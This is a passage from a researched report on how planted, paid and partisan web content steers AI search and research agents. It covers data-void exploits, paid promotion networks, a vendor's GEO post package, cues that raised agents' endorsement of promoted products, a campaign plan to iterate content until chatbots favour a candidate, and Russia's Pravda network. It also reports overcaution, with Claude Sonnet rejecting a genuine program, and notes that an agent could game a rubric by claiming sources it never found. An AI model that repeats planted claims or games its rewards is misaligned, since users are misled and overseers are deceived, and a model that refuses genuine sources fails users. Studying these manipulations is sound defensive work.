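EchoSpec is also the name of the training method. The researchers create versions of the Wikipedia collection for which they know what the agent should do. Some versions contain copies of a true or false claim, some repeat the primary evidence, and others change or remove it.

A larger model first produces examples of good research, with a hint about which articles to look for. In these examples, it searches for the people and places that link the question to the answer, instead of accepting the first claim it sees. The researchers delete the hints and have the smaller model imitate the examples. They then use reinforcement learning with a new reward:

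| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, primary evidence found | 1 |
| Correctly declining to answer | 1 |
| Correct answer, primary evidence not found | 0.25 |
| Declining a question that has an answer | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −0.1 |

There is also a smaller bonus for finding the relevant articles, whatever the agent answers.

The penalty gives the agent a reason to decline when it is unsure. If it has found the primary evidence and has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − 0.1(1 − p) on average, which beats declining when p is above 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%. Without the primary evidence, a correct answer earns only 0.25, and the threshold rises to 0.1 ÷ 0.35, or about 29%. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel out the size of the penalty in groups where every attempt fails, so the researchers subtract the average but leave out the division.

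The method roughly halved how often Qwen followed eight false copies, but the new reward wasn't enough on its own. Without the examples to imitate, Qwen still followed the false copies 69.4% of the time, and with the examples but no reinforcement learning, it did so 47.2% of the time. With only the penalty for wrong answers removed, the rate was 29.3%, but Qwen declined to answer less often when the evidence was missing. The penalty seems to help an agent admit that it doesn't know, and the examples and practice seem to teach it to look further.

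With eight false copies, the trained agent still found the primary evidence for only 26% of questions and answered 17% correctly. Qwen also switched more often when different models wrote the training and test copies (38.8% of the time, versus 19.0% when the same model wrote both). The agent's caution also led it to decline 27.8% of questions whose evidence was available.

TrustRAG, a program that removes groups of suspicious passages, needed no training and did slightly better than EchoSpec against eight copies, with a switching rate of 22.8%. But it did much worse against a single copy, at 35.4%, and the agent still usually missed the primary evidence. Using both methods together reduced the rate for eight copies to 12.8%.

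EchoSpec's training depends on knowing which passage settles each question, and there may be no such passage for a query like "best home insurer". The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested the method on live web search, where publishers can manipulate the rankings.

### Rewarding reliable evidence

One way to avoid rewarding a well-cited falsehood is to reward citations only when the final answer is correct. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) do this in *Chaining the Evidence* with a method called CaRR, which they use on difficult questions with one known answer. A model breaks each question into the facts needed to answer it. A fact counts only if the agent names the people or things involved, the cited pages fully support it, and it connects to the final answer through other supported facts.

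A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations are. A correct one earns:

0.7 + 0.3 × (share of facts established ÷ highest share in the group)

The program checks at most 20 cited addresses, so an agent can't raise its score by citing everything it finds. On BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, the larger of two agents trained this way scored 24.8%, compared with 18.9% for one trained only on correct answers.

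CaRR would give no reward to an answer based on the insurer's boast if the recorded answer were another company. But a question about the best insurer usually has no recorded answer. Even when there is one, CaRR doesn't check whether the pages that support the intermediate facts are reliable, or require the names the agent finds along the way to be correct.

For open questions, developers could add rubric items that demand good sources. Evidence from DeepRubric suggests that specific items can catch errors. Zhu, Wei and colleagues changed three to five facts in each of 750 reports and had a judge compare the altered reports with the originals. The judge scored the original higher 93.9% of the time using their rubrics, and 86.8% of the time using rubrics that a model wrote from the question and search results. But a rubric can only catch errors in the facts it covers, and the correct versions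 of those facts came from Wikipedia and academic papers.

An item that asks for independent sources is harder to judge. DR Tulu's rubric judge receives the question, the report and the rubric item, but not the cited pages. It would have to rely on how the report describes its sources, and an agent might learn to write "independent experts agree" without finding any. DR Tulu also drops new rubric items on which all the reports score the same. If every report relies on insurers' pages, an item that asks for independent tests will be dropped. Keeping it wouldn't help much, because GRPO learns only from differences between the reports' scores.

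The reward could also multiply each claim's support score by a score for the reliability of its source. If X's page had a reliability of 0.3 and the independent test had 0.9, the boast would score 0.30 and the careful comparison 0.60. More generally, the comparison scores higher if the reliability of X's page is less than two thirds of the test's.

A single score for each website wouldn't work very well, and the score would need to depend on the claim too. An insurer's page is a poor source on whether it is the best insurer, but probably the best source on what its policies cover. A low default score for unfamiliar sites would also penalise a gardener who published their own dandelion counts.

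Publishers could also try to raise their scores. If the score depended on the website, X could pay for a place in a well-known newspaper's list of the best insurers. If a model scored each page by reading it, X could rewrite its page until the model rated it as reliable. When its rewrites had to avoid detection, the optimizer in the shopping experiments similarly replaced superlatives with neutral, factual prose. Such changes would make X's page more pleasant to read, but X would still have written it.

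## How commercial content steers recommendations

In October 2026, researchers asked Baidu's Wenxin assistant to rank road-bike brands. In two of three runs, it described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *GEOHunter* that the brand called king was a client of a network of accounts that publishes paid promotion on Chinese content sites. Over about two years, 188 of those accounts had published 1,185 articles naming the brand, 896 of them rankings. Of the 98 references behind Wenxin's answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles.

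An AI assistant most easily turns a seller's claim into advice when the question is narrow. Few independent reviewers have compared hot tubs for people with sciatica, so a search for the best one might return little besides what sellers have written. A maker's page that calls its tub the highest-rated for sciatica answers the question directly, so it is easy to cite. Other blogs repeat the claim, which makes it look like common knowledge. The assistant then repeats it to the reader without mentioning that the maker paid for it.

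The assistant's sources may not have contained a disclosure for it to repeat. The accounts that Tang and colleagues studied present themselves as news outlets or experts. On Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, the median account has nine followers. With so few followers, these accounts depend on search engines and assistants to find their articles.

### Data voids

A data void is a query for which little reliable material exists, so a few pages can determine the answer. Golebiewski and boyd described the problem in ordinary search engines. A void can appear when news breaks before reporters have confirmed anything, when someone coins a new term, or when people keep searching for an old term after most writers have stopped using it. New products can also create voids, because at first the seller may be the only one who has written about them.

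A reader may notice a void when a page of search results lists only blogs and obscure forums. A written answer looks much the same however few pages it draws on.

BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* reports that, according to Google, about 15% of searches in 2025 were new. A new query isn't necessarily a void, because an unusual question about running shoes can still draw on thousands of shoe reviews. But generative engines also write their own queries, and some are narrower than the reader's, so an ordinary question can lead an engine into a void without the reader knowing.

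For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), Guerra, Jobe and colleagues identified or created 56 data voids, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro questions that used the relevant terms. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of the answers, and in 42.3% when the page was on one of the more visible websites.

Only 26.8% of the cited or used content came with a warning about the page. About 22% of all answers therefore passed on the page's content without one. Asking in a sceptical tone helped slightly, and there was no large difference between the three models.

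### The hot-dog champion and the made-up protocol

In 2026, BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a joke article on his own website ranking the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs, a topic with little existing coverage, and put himself first. Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews, the Gemini app and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, according to Germain's account, which Search Engine Journal quotes. Claude did not repeat it as fact. Germain's site had very little search traffic, so the tactic had not required a popular website.

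The stunt worked on a question that almost nobody asks and that no other source had answered. According to BGR, Germain's report also described self-serving posts about cannabis gummies, hair-transplant clinics and companies that sell gold for retirement accounts. People do ask about these topics, but sellers face more competition on them.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in the Fudan University paper *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, published articles on nine sites that AI search tools often cite. The articles covered a fictional "Cactus Gravity Protocol", whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and a fictional keyboard. Each contained invented details, such as names and numbers, that the researchers could recognise in an answer. They then asked ten tools five questions on each topic every day for a week. Search Engine Journal covered the paper in October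 2026 in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*.

| Topic | Tools that cited a post | Answers citing a post | Answers repeating an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional protocol | 8 of 10 | 129 (about 39%) | 66 |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 16 (about 5%) | 3 |
| Fictional keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 (about 9%) | 4 |

The percentages assume that the 1,004 answers were divided evenly among the topics. The last column counts answers only from the day a tool first cited a post. ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and Google's AI search all cited the protocol. Of these four, only Perplexity cited a post about programmers, and none cited a post about the keyboard.

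The paper reports higher citation rates because it leaves out the answers each tool gave before it first cited the protocol posts. By that measure, ChatGPT cited the posts in 7 of 20 answers, or 35%. Those 20 answers cover four days, so ChatGPT's rate over the full week was probably closer to 20%.

The programmer posts competed with everything already written on the subject, and Liu and colleagues think this diluted them. The keyboard result is harder to explain because, as with the protocol, nobody else had written about the product. The most likely reason is the type of question. The researchers asked what the protocol was, which only their own posts could answer. For the keyboard, they asked what would suit a given situation, how products compared and whether to buy. Reviews of real keyboards could help answer those questions, so they probably weren't data voids, even though the keyboard's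 name was.

The test can't confirm this explanation, because the topic, the competition and the type of question all changed together. The keyboard did have some success with Qwen, which cited the posts in 20 of 35 answers, although only one answer repeated an invented detail. A seller could get many citations this way and still have little influence on what the answers recommend.

In a follow-up with ten more made-up topics, nine produced at least one citation or invented detail. The team also bought a $14 package of posts about a made-up research topic from a GEO vendor, and ByteDance's Doubao cited one of the posts within an hour. This single purchase doesn't show how often such packages work. Search Engine Journal points out that none of the topics was a real brand.

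### Paid articles about real brands

The study of the Chinese network did look at real brands. Tang and colleagues linked 1,985 accounts on three platforms to 466,357 promotional articles. They had ordered only two of the articles themselves, so they knew those were paid for. They inferred payment for the rest from signs such as several accounts promoting the same obscure brand on the same day.

About 96% of the network's articles for lesser-known clients promoted ordinary goods and services. Some of these could still do harm, since health products made up 17% and financial services 14%. An assistant cited one page that ranked a supplement first for a "lung-clearing effect" supposedly 87% ahead of its rivals.

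The researchers put nine shopping questions to nine assistants. Of the 1,580 cited pages they could retrieve, accounts in the network had written 4.5%. The share rises to 20% if it includes every page that names the relevant client, but that also counts genuine coverage. In a second test, they asked about 14 other clients and compared how often answers named the client and the leading brand in its category. These are the results for six of the assistants:

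| Assistant | Cited pages by the network | Cited pages by the network or naming the client | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | 18% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Gemini | 2% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

Wenxin probably cites the network so much because it relies on Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing platform, where the network has many accounts. Liu and colleagues also found that Wenxin relied on Baijiahao, which supplied 20% of Wenxin's citations in March.

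Across eight assistants, answers named the client 52% of the time and the category leader 68% of the time. The clients' rate seems remarkably high for obscure brands. Comparing it with the leaders' rate shows how prominent the clients are, but not whether the articles caused that prominence. To show that, the researchers would need to compare the clients with similar brands that don't pay for articles.

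Other results also cast doubt on a simple causal explanation. Wenxin cited the network far more than any other assistant in the first test but named clients less often than average in the second, though the two tests used different questions. Clients with more articles weren't named more often. The category mattered much more. Answers named the client at least 79% of the time in five categories and at most 17% of the time in four, including cat food and air conditioners. Those are crowded markets, which would fit the idea of data voids, but whether a category had a dominant leader didn't explain the pattern.

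Answers repeat the articles' particular claims, which is the best evidence that the articles have some influence. Wenxin would be unlikely to generate a king and four queens without them. In the first test, answers named the client 59% of the time when a cited page named it, and 15% otherwise. The difference could partly reflect brands that are well known enough to appear in both the cited pages and the answers.

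### What engines find when they search

Engines may have a lot of this kind of material to choose from. In a December 2025 study, Ahrefs asked ChatGPT for various recommendations. BGR reports that about 67% of ChatGPT's sources were blogs and lists, and that about a third of those were on sites Ahrefs considered low-authority. Ahrefs sells tools to marketers who publish such pages, so it benefits if they believe the pages matter. The 67% may also include lists by independent reviewers, so it doesn't measure how much of the material sellers wrote.

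Jiang and colleagues found no clear difference in date between cited and uncited pages. BGR says recency was the biggest factor in whether ChatGPT used a post, because nearly 80% of more than 1,000 cited posts had been updated that year. That figure is weak evidence without knowing how many uncited posts were equally recent.

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SAFESEARCH* that 4.3% of top results for ordinary searches (380 of 8,933) came from probable content farms or similar sites, with shallow articles, heavy advertising or no checkable sources. If these pages were spread evenly, about 36% of searches with ten results would include at least one (1 − 0.957¹⁰). The real figure should be lower because the pages probably cluster around obscure queries.

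The researchers also asked a small model 1,000 health questions with and without web search. Searching changed its yes-or-no position on 46 of them, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. They had deliberately chosen questions without a settled answer. Some of the changes may also have been random, since the engines that Kirsten and colleagues tested changed at least 9% of such answers within five minutes.

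Deep research agents run many more searches, but *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that the agents often return to the same small set of pages that ordinary users can edit.

### When an agent recommends what it reads

A search agent can cite a seller's page without recommending the product. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (June 2026) tested how often agents do recommend it, which they call endorsement. For each of 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, they chose a product or service and replaced one to three of the ten search results with pages promoting it. A language model then judged whether the agent's answer recommended the product or service.

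The 13 models endorsed the promoted product in 13.4% of cases on average, with rates ranging from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The rate for GPT-5.4 mini was 0.8%. Sonnet's result is consistent with Claude's rejection of Germain's hot-dog story, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed the product 12.5% of the time.

The result also depended on which cue the pages used:

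| Cue | Average endorsement rate | Highest of 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text or a misleading search preview | 1.3% | 18.2% |
| One source that looks authoritative | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Several sources that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An authoritative-looking source that others cite | 37.2% | 75.0% |

The cruder tricks did not change most of the models' recommendations, but signs of expertise and agreement did. People also rely on these signs, which is reasonable when they are genuine. The models failed to detect that the apparent experts and seemingly independent sources had a common origin.

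Endorsement rose with the number of different sources that agreed. Repeating one source made no difference, although it did in Schuster and colleagues' multiple-choice tests. A source's position in the results made no difference either. Ten blogs that each praise a hot tub therefore seem to pose a greater risk than one blog that praises it ten times.

These rates apply only when the search returns the promotional pages, which the agent's first search always did, so they should be lower in practice. But counting only outright endorsements misses some influence. When combining authority and citations didn't produce a recommendation, 15% of the answers still moved noticeably towards the seller's claim.

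The researchers ran the models in their own search program, not in the companies' consumer services. In earlier work by Nestaas and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, planted text changed which products commercial search engines chose, which suggests that the problem affects consumer services too.

### Whether buyers get worse products

*SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether promotion leads agents to recommend products that don't meet the buyer's needs, since an endorsement of a good product does the buyer little harm. Its 600 requests covered six kinds of product, including baby monitors, office chairs and software that transcribes meetings. GPT-5.5 listed each buyer's firm requirements and preferences, and people checked a sample of these lists. The agent being tested wasn't given the lists.

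For each request, the researchers picked three products that weren't the best choice and promoted them one at a time by changing a single seller-controlled source and leaving the others truthful. For example, a buyer might need transcription software whose cheapest plan includes single sign-on (a shared company login). The promoted product's page would claim to offer this, while another source in the context showed that it didn't.

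The most effective of the 22 kinds of promotion raised a flawed product's chance of reaching the top three by up to 83.2 percentage points. Promotion also raised the rate of recommendations that broke one of the buyer's firm requirements by up to 63.8 points. Both figures are worst cases, and they can't be compared with the 31.4% endorsement rate for Gemini because the studies allowed different edits and counted different outcomes.

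As a control, the study included a truthful rewrite in the same ten-line format that still mentioned the product's main drawback. This separates the effect of misleading content from the effect of a tidier page. But the study promoted only inferior products, so any successful promotion necessarily made the recommendations worse. The results show how badly promotion can mislead an agent, but not how often sellers' pages do so in practice.

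### When sellers' pages are useful

However, much of what sellers publish is accurate, and buyers need it. The seller usually knows a product's price, size and limitations before anyone else. In the single sign-on example, a pricing page exposes the false claim, and sellers normally write their own pricing pages. For a new industrial fitting, the maker's page may be the only source, and an assistant that refused to use it would have nothing to tell the buyer.

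Too much suspicion also causes problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every manipulated page in the endorsement study, but it also rejected OpenClaw, a genuine program for running AI agents, in eight of ten tests with no manipulated pages. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake, accepting invented add-ons for agents in 17 of 18 tests. Excluding pages that ordinary users can edit has a drawback too, as Zhang and colleagues found that it made research reports worse.

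As with the insurer's page, the reply is convincing for facts about a product, but much less so for claims that it is the best or safest. Suspicious writing doesn't reliably show which claims to distrust, because honest edits and manipulation both work by changing the text the engine reads, as Martinez points out.

Accurate pages can also lead to a bad recommendation. Suppose five companies make hot tubs that would suit someone with sciatica, but only one has written about the condition. Its page may be entirely true, and the assistant may report it correctly and cite it, yet still recommend a tub that is only the fourth best of the five.

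## How partisan content steers political answers

A minor election can be a data void too. In 2026, a man in the Denver area ran for the board of the regional transit district. When voters asked chatbots about the race, they were often told that the office didn't exist. The candidate got himself a profile on Ballotpedia, a widely used election information website, and arranged profiles for his opponents so that the site would list the race. Jordan Haines tells this story in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention*. He is chief technology officer of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to seek office, and his team built CampSight, which shows campaigns what chatbots say about them.

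Those profiles probably helped voters as much as they helped the candidate, since they covered his opponents too. Most campaign work on chatbots is more one-sided, but still done openly. Candidates are adding question-and-answer pages to their websites and turning short policy blurbs into detailed positions, according to WTOP News' *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026). Haines says the new wording then turns up in chatbots' answers. He also finds that chatbots rarely use paywalled news articles, so a campaign's free page may have little competition in a town whose only newspaper charges for access.

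Appearing in a chatbot's answer is worth more when the answer favors a candidate. Haines calls chatbots "surprisingly willing" to recommend and rank candidates, though their answers depend on how the question is worded. In May 2026, the Washington news outlet NOTUS asked ChatGPT about Roy Cooper, the Democratic nominee for Senate in North Carolina. When asked about his record on crime, ChatGPT gave the views of both his critics and his supporters. But when asked whether moderate Republicans should support him, it called him "a poor fit" for those who want fiscal conservatism or traditional law-and-order policies.

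Mike Gehrke, a longtime Democratic researcher at the consultancy GPS Impact, tested how well campaigns' own pages do in AI search. His Campaigns & Elections article, *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant*, describes the 2025 race for governor of New Jersey. Republican Jack Ciattarelli's website scored 74 on the firm's GEO scale, and Democrat Mikie Sherrill's scored 66. But when the firm asked Google's AI what Ciattarelli would do on healthcare, the answer cited none of his pages. Its sources included a union federation and Planned Parenthood, which had both endorsed Sherrill. About half of the citations in the answers about Sherrill went to pages she controlled.

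Gehrke blames Ciattarelli's result partly on missing structured data and question-and-answer formatting. This isn't very convincing, because Google says its AI features don't need structured data, and Sherrill's campaign site also had technical faults, including policies in PDF files. Her advantage came mostly from her YouTube videos and her congressional website, which a challenger who has never held office can't copy. The site with the higher score also did worse, which counts against the score, though two candidates are too few to judge it.

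### The strategy paper for a governor's race

In October 2026, Reuters described a slide presentation written for the campaign of Mike Minogue, the Republican challenging Governor Maura Healey of Massachusetts. Visigent, a firm in Austin, Texas, wrote it. The aim was to have ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots present Minogue as the preferred choice on issues such as taxes and housing. Visigent proposed to:

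- create hundreds of policy pages that chatbots could easily use, along with citations on the websites they often cite
- buy placements on high-authority sites that the models already cite
- produce content for Reddit and YouTube
- track how the major chatbots answer political questions, and keep changing the content until the answers reflect Minogue's platform

The plan was a proposal, and Reuters doesn't report that Minogue's campaign bought it or carried out any part of it. The campaign didn't respond to requests for comment. Thomas Howell, Visigent's chief executive, says the firm has six political campaigns as clients but won't name them. The presentation is good evidence of what one firm was selling in 2026, but it doesn't show what voters in Massachusetts read.

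The paid placements are more troubling than the policy pages because a paid article on another site can look like independent support, as paid articles promoting hot tubs and road bikes do. Readers who follow a citation to a candidate's own website can see whose claims they are reading.

A campaign that keeps rewriting its content until a chatbot gives the answer it wants can also mislead itself about which changes worked. Suppose a chatbot names a candidate as the best on housing in 20% of its answers, whatever the candidate publishes. If a firm rewrites the content ten times and asks the question once after each rewrite, the chance of at least one favourable answer is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the firm stops at the first favourable answer, the last rewrite will seem to have worked. To avoid this, the firm would have to ask the question many times after each rewrite and track some topics on which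 it had changed nothing.

Campaigns have a financial reason to insist on such checks. If the firm that runs the tests also earns a success fee, it has little incentive to repeat a question once it has a favourable answer. According to Reuters, strategists tie their fees to "AI recommendation share", meaning how often chatbots return the candidate, and the top success fee in Visigent's presentation was $200,000 for a "category win". Howell says political work starts at $5,000 a month and can reach $50,000 with paid placements. CampSight mostly sells monitoring and advice, and charges smaller campaigns $9 to $250 a month.

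Visigent's presentation calls Reddit "disproportionately weighted in retrieval". Haines told Reuters that in the summer of 2025, what people wrote on Reddit was appearing in AI answers the next day. He had feared this would become a serious problem, but says the models have been fairly good at telling reputable information from the rest in 2026. Neither he nor Visigent gives figures. If Haines is right, a tactic that worked when a campaign signed its contract could stop working by election day.

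It is unclear how many campaigns do any of this. In May, NOTUS interviewed more than a dozen strategists from both parties, and most knew of little serious work on chatbots. "Nobody has written that playbook yet," said Pat Dennis, president of the liberal group American Bridge 21st Century. By late October, Run for Something's president said dozens of campaigns were using CampSight and more than 300 candidates and organisations were on its waiting list.

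### Attacks that are accurate and one-sided

Dennis's group, American Bridge, is one of the few that openly try to shape what chatbots say about the other side. It does opposition research, collecting damaging information about Republican candidates. Kelsie Taggart, one of its vice presidents, told NOTUS that in 2025 the group began a serious effort to publish this research in a form that AI search can find and use.

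Opposition research can mislead even when all of it is true. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about two candidates by citing five documented failures of the first and none of the second's, because only the first has an organised opponent that writes for chatbots. Every citation supports its sentence, so the answer would get full marks from a reward based on citation support. The opponent's pages could also pass all of Martinez's tests for honest optimization if the opponent signs them and keeps the facts in context. The answer misleads through its selection of facts, and a reader can't see that from the answer.

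Two news researchers make a similar complaint in Politico Magazine, writing that voters are getting "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries" (quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?*, 2026). A chatbot may repeat a party leaflet's points in the same even tone as the rest of its answer, so readers may not recognize them as partisan, as they usually would when reading the leaflet itself.

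### Wrong answers that nobody planted

Chatbots also make mistakes about elections that campaigns did not cause. A project by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven AI products, and NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports the results for October. Of the answers about how and when to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Across all questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. Some chatbots also listed candidates to vote for.

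Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objects that the nonprofit ran part of the test through Claude's API, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit says it compared Claude's API with its website and got similar results. That check was worth doing because the two can differ, as with ChatGPT, whose API and website cite quite different pages.

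In an earlier study, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok over 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That is about seven times the rate in the October test, but the two studies were five months apart, used different questions and chatbots, and may have counted errors differently. Forum AI also reports that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. Because failing on any one of these was enough, the figure is little help in judging how common each problem was.

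Ordinary errors make steering harder to detect. If a chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline, the most likely cause is an old page or a bad summary, and a false claim about a candidate can have the same causes. To show that a partisan page steered an answer, researchers need to find the page among the citations, recognise one of its distinctive details in the answer, or compare answers with and without the page.

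Some of the people who measure these errors also sell advice to campaigns. The consultancy Dewey Square ran the October test, and Tim Chambers, who speaks for it, also advises candidates on how to do better in AI answers, as Marketplace reports. Consultants who sell such advice benefit when campaigns worry about chatbots, though this doesn't make the figures wrong.

### Russia's Pravda network

The best-known attempts to steer political answers come from Russia. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested the leading chatbots on false stories from a network of websites posing as local newspapers (Sadeghi, 2024). John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida, had created the network. The chatbots repeated the stories convincingly in a third of their responses.

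In 2025, attention moved to another network, called Pravda. It consists of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites based in Moscow, according to The Decoder, and publishes large numbers of articles. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard believes the network is trying to influence chatbots more than human readers, which would make it an early example of such propaganda.

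NewsGuard has since tested chatbots on similar claims several times, once together with NPR:

| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten chatbots, March 2025 | False claims spread by the Pravda network | Repeated in 33% of answers |
| Claude, May 2025 | 45 prompts about false claims spread by the network | Repeated in 3 answers (6.7%) |
| Ten chatbots, later test | One invented story about the speaker of Moldova's parliament | Repeated by 6 chatbots |
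| Several chatbots, 2026 | 30 questions on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods | Debunked about 75% of the time |

The rates can't be read as a trend because the claims and the chatbots changed from test to test. Unlike the other rows, the last row counts failures to debunk a claim, which can include vague answers and partial challenges as well as repeating the claim.

Chatbots can also repeat a Pravda site's claims without citing the site, so a drop in citations doesn't necessarily mean a drop in repeated claims. In the May 2025 test, Claude cited no Pravda site in any of its three false answers, according to NewsGuard. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the network's sites directly in March 2025, but then used the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network, as sources. Counting only links to Pravda's websites would have missed those posts.

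Improvements do not always last. NewsGuard tested Claude again in 2026 and describes the results as a departure from its past performance. Claude repeated a Russian claim by presenting a fabricated report in the French magazine *Le Point* as real. It also gave false information about claims spread by Iranian state-affiliated outlets and pro-Iran sources during that year's war between the US and Iran.

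### Flooding or data voids

There are two explanations for why a chatbot would repeat Pravda's claims. The first is that the network publishes so many copies of a claim that they crowd into search results or training data, a tactic that Lawfare calls "LLM grooming". The second is that the network succeeds where reliable outlets have published little, and a single article might have worked just as well. On this view, the main problem is the uneven quality of online information, and warnings about hostile governments exaggerate their power over AI.

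The explanations make different predictions about subjects that reporters have covered well. If volume is enough, Pravda's version should often appear in chatbots' answers on those subjects too, but if data voids are the cause, it should rarely appear. The result of one question in the 2026 test fits the second prediction. After Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that when testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot in the test and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise. The attack was a major news event, so the chatbots had plenty of accurate reports to find.

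Experiments with planted articles support this. Liu and colleagues' posts got into far more answers about a protocol they had made up than about junior programmers, a subject with much more competing content. Repetition can still have an effect of its own, as it did on Yang and colleagues' search agents, but only one passage in that test stated the right answer, so the test resembled a data void more than a major news story.

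The 33% figure is alarming largely because of how NewsGuard chooses its questions. It asks about falsehoods that the network has spread, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses. But the resulting rate applies only to questions about those falsehoods, which most voters will never ask. If one political question in 1,000 (an invented figure) touched on such a claim, a 33% failure rate would affect about one political answer in 3,000. A test using ordinary questions would find fewer failures, but it might miss the few subjects where propaganda does real damage.

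The network can do harm even if the data-void explanation is right, because a propagandist can fill gaps in coverage on purpose. They can look for subjects that reporters have neglected, or invent a story that no reporter has had a reason to deny. According to Lawfare, once fringe sites have repeated a story and its particular terms widely enough, AI systems that summarise those sites can reinforce the falsehood. Flooding and data voids are then two parts of the same process, and the dispute is about which matters more.

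The remedy depends on the cause. If the main cause is the volume of propaganda, excluding the network's sites from search results should solve most of the problem. If it is a lack of reliable coverage, another source can fill the gap after those sites are excluded, which is roughly what happened when Copilot turned to VK. Accurate reporting on neglected subjects would help in either case, but nobody can publish a correction before the false story exists. The NewsGuard tests can't show which cause matters more, because they don't vary the amount of propaganda and the amount of reliable coverage separately.

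A story released just before an election can create its own void. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video had links to Russia and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it. It argues that a chatbot can give such a story more credibility than any social media post could. That is plausible, since people who see a rumour on social media may well check it with a chatbot.

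NPR counted how often each tool left a false narrative entirely unchallenged, and chatbots did better than search engines. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse, though they still challenged the narratives most of the time. Mike Caulfield, who studies how people check information online, told NPR that chatbots with web search are a "good way for users to start" looking into such claims. People who switch from a list of links to a chatbot may therefore see fewer unchallenged falsehoods from foreign governments, while those who read only the summary above the links may see more.

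### From an answer to a vote

A partisan page can lead a chatbot to cite it, repeat its claim, or change how somebody votes. Audits have measured citation and repetition fairly often. Researchers have also measured effects on voting, but with chatbots instructed to persuade.

In the main experiments, months before the 2024 US election, Cornell University professor David Rand and his team had a chatbot try to persuade Kamala Harris's supporters to back Donald Trump, and Trump's supporters to back Harris. The conversations lasted about six minutes on average. Rand told Marketplace that the effects were perhaps three to four times as large as those of a standard political advertisement. Scientific American reports that two papers on such experiments, in *Nature* and *Science*, show that chatbots can shift political attitudes even when their claims are wrong.

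Rand credits the chatbots' ability to produce a lot of information and explain it clearly. But the chatbots sometimes cited unsubstantiated evidence as a conversation went on, and those arguing for right-leaning politicians made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, according to The New York Times.

A campaign that publishes a policy page has much less control than Rand's team had. It can't tell ChatGPT to argue for its candidate, answer a voter's objections or keep the conversation going. At best, it gets a favourable sentence or two into an answer that also draws on other sources, and the voter may not read that far or may not believe it. Haines told WTOP News that voters now ask candidates at the door whether something ChatGPT said about them is true, so the answers do reach people, but at least some of them want to check what they read.

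None of these studies traced a partisan page's influence from publication to a vote. Researchers could test most of that sequence by giving volunteers the same chatbot and the same questions about a real race, but including a campaign's page in the search results for only a random half of them. Asking everyone how they intend to vote before the conversation, just after it and a month later would show whether the page changed their intentions and whether the change lasted.

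Until then, only rough guesses are possible. Cameron Hickey of the National Conference on Citizenship told Reuters that about 25% of eligible voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote. In a district with 100,000 voters, that would be 25,000 people. If a campaign's pages altered 10% of the answers, and 2% of the people who read an altered answer switched sides, the pages would reach 2,500 people and switch 50 votes, moving the margin by 100. The 10% and 2% are invented figures. A shift that size would rarely decide a race for governor, but it could decide one for a school board or a transit district, where the pages might alter far more than 10% of the answers because so little else is online.

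<!-- Note to the editor: this section leaves out the Kalamazoo Beacon network. The research notes say the NPR article on it was marked "not to be used", under any address, and leave the decision on the KJZZ copy to you; no decision was recorded. If you clear it, the material belongs after "Attacks that are accurate and one-sided". -->

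## What search operators and regulators can do about it

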